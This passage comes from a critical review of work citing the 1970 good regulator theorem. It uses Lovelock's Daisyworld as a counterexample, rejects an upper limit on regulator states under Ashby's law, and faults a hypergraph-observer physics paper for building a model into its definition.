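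But it would not cover one of their own examples, Daisyworld. This is James Lovelock's simulation of a planet where black and white daisies keep the temperature steady because they absorb different amounts of sunlight and grow best at a certain temperature. The daisies regulate the planet well, but it is hard to see where they would contain a good approximation of the planet.

Alicea and colleagues also argue that a regulator can have too many states. They compare a three-state regulator of a six-state system with a 20-state regulator of a three-state system, and consider the second a poor match. Neither the 1970 theorem nor Ashby's law of requisite variety implies an upper limit. Ashby's law sets a minimum number of responses, and a regulator can leave extra ones unused.

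*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* is about a speculative theory of physics in which space and time arise from a changing network. It cites the 1970 theorem but relies on the version by Virgo and colleagues to show that any lasting observer in such a network can be interpreted as having a model of its surroundings.

The argument has two problems. Virgo and colleagues require a set of acceptable states that the observer and its surroundings never leave, and the paper does not specify one when it checks their conditions. More seriously, the paper defines a lasting observer as one whose *internal model* keeps its average prediction error as low as possible. Because the definition already includes a model, the conclusion follows without either of the cited theorems.
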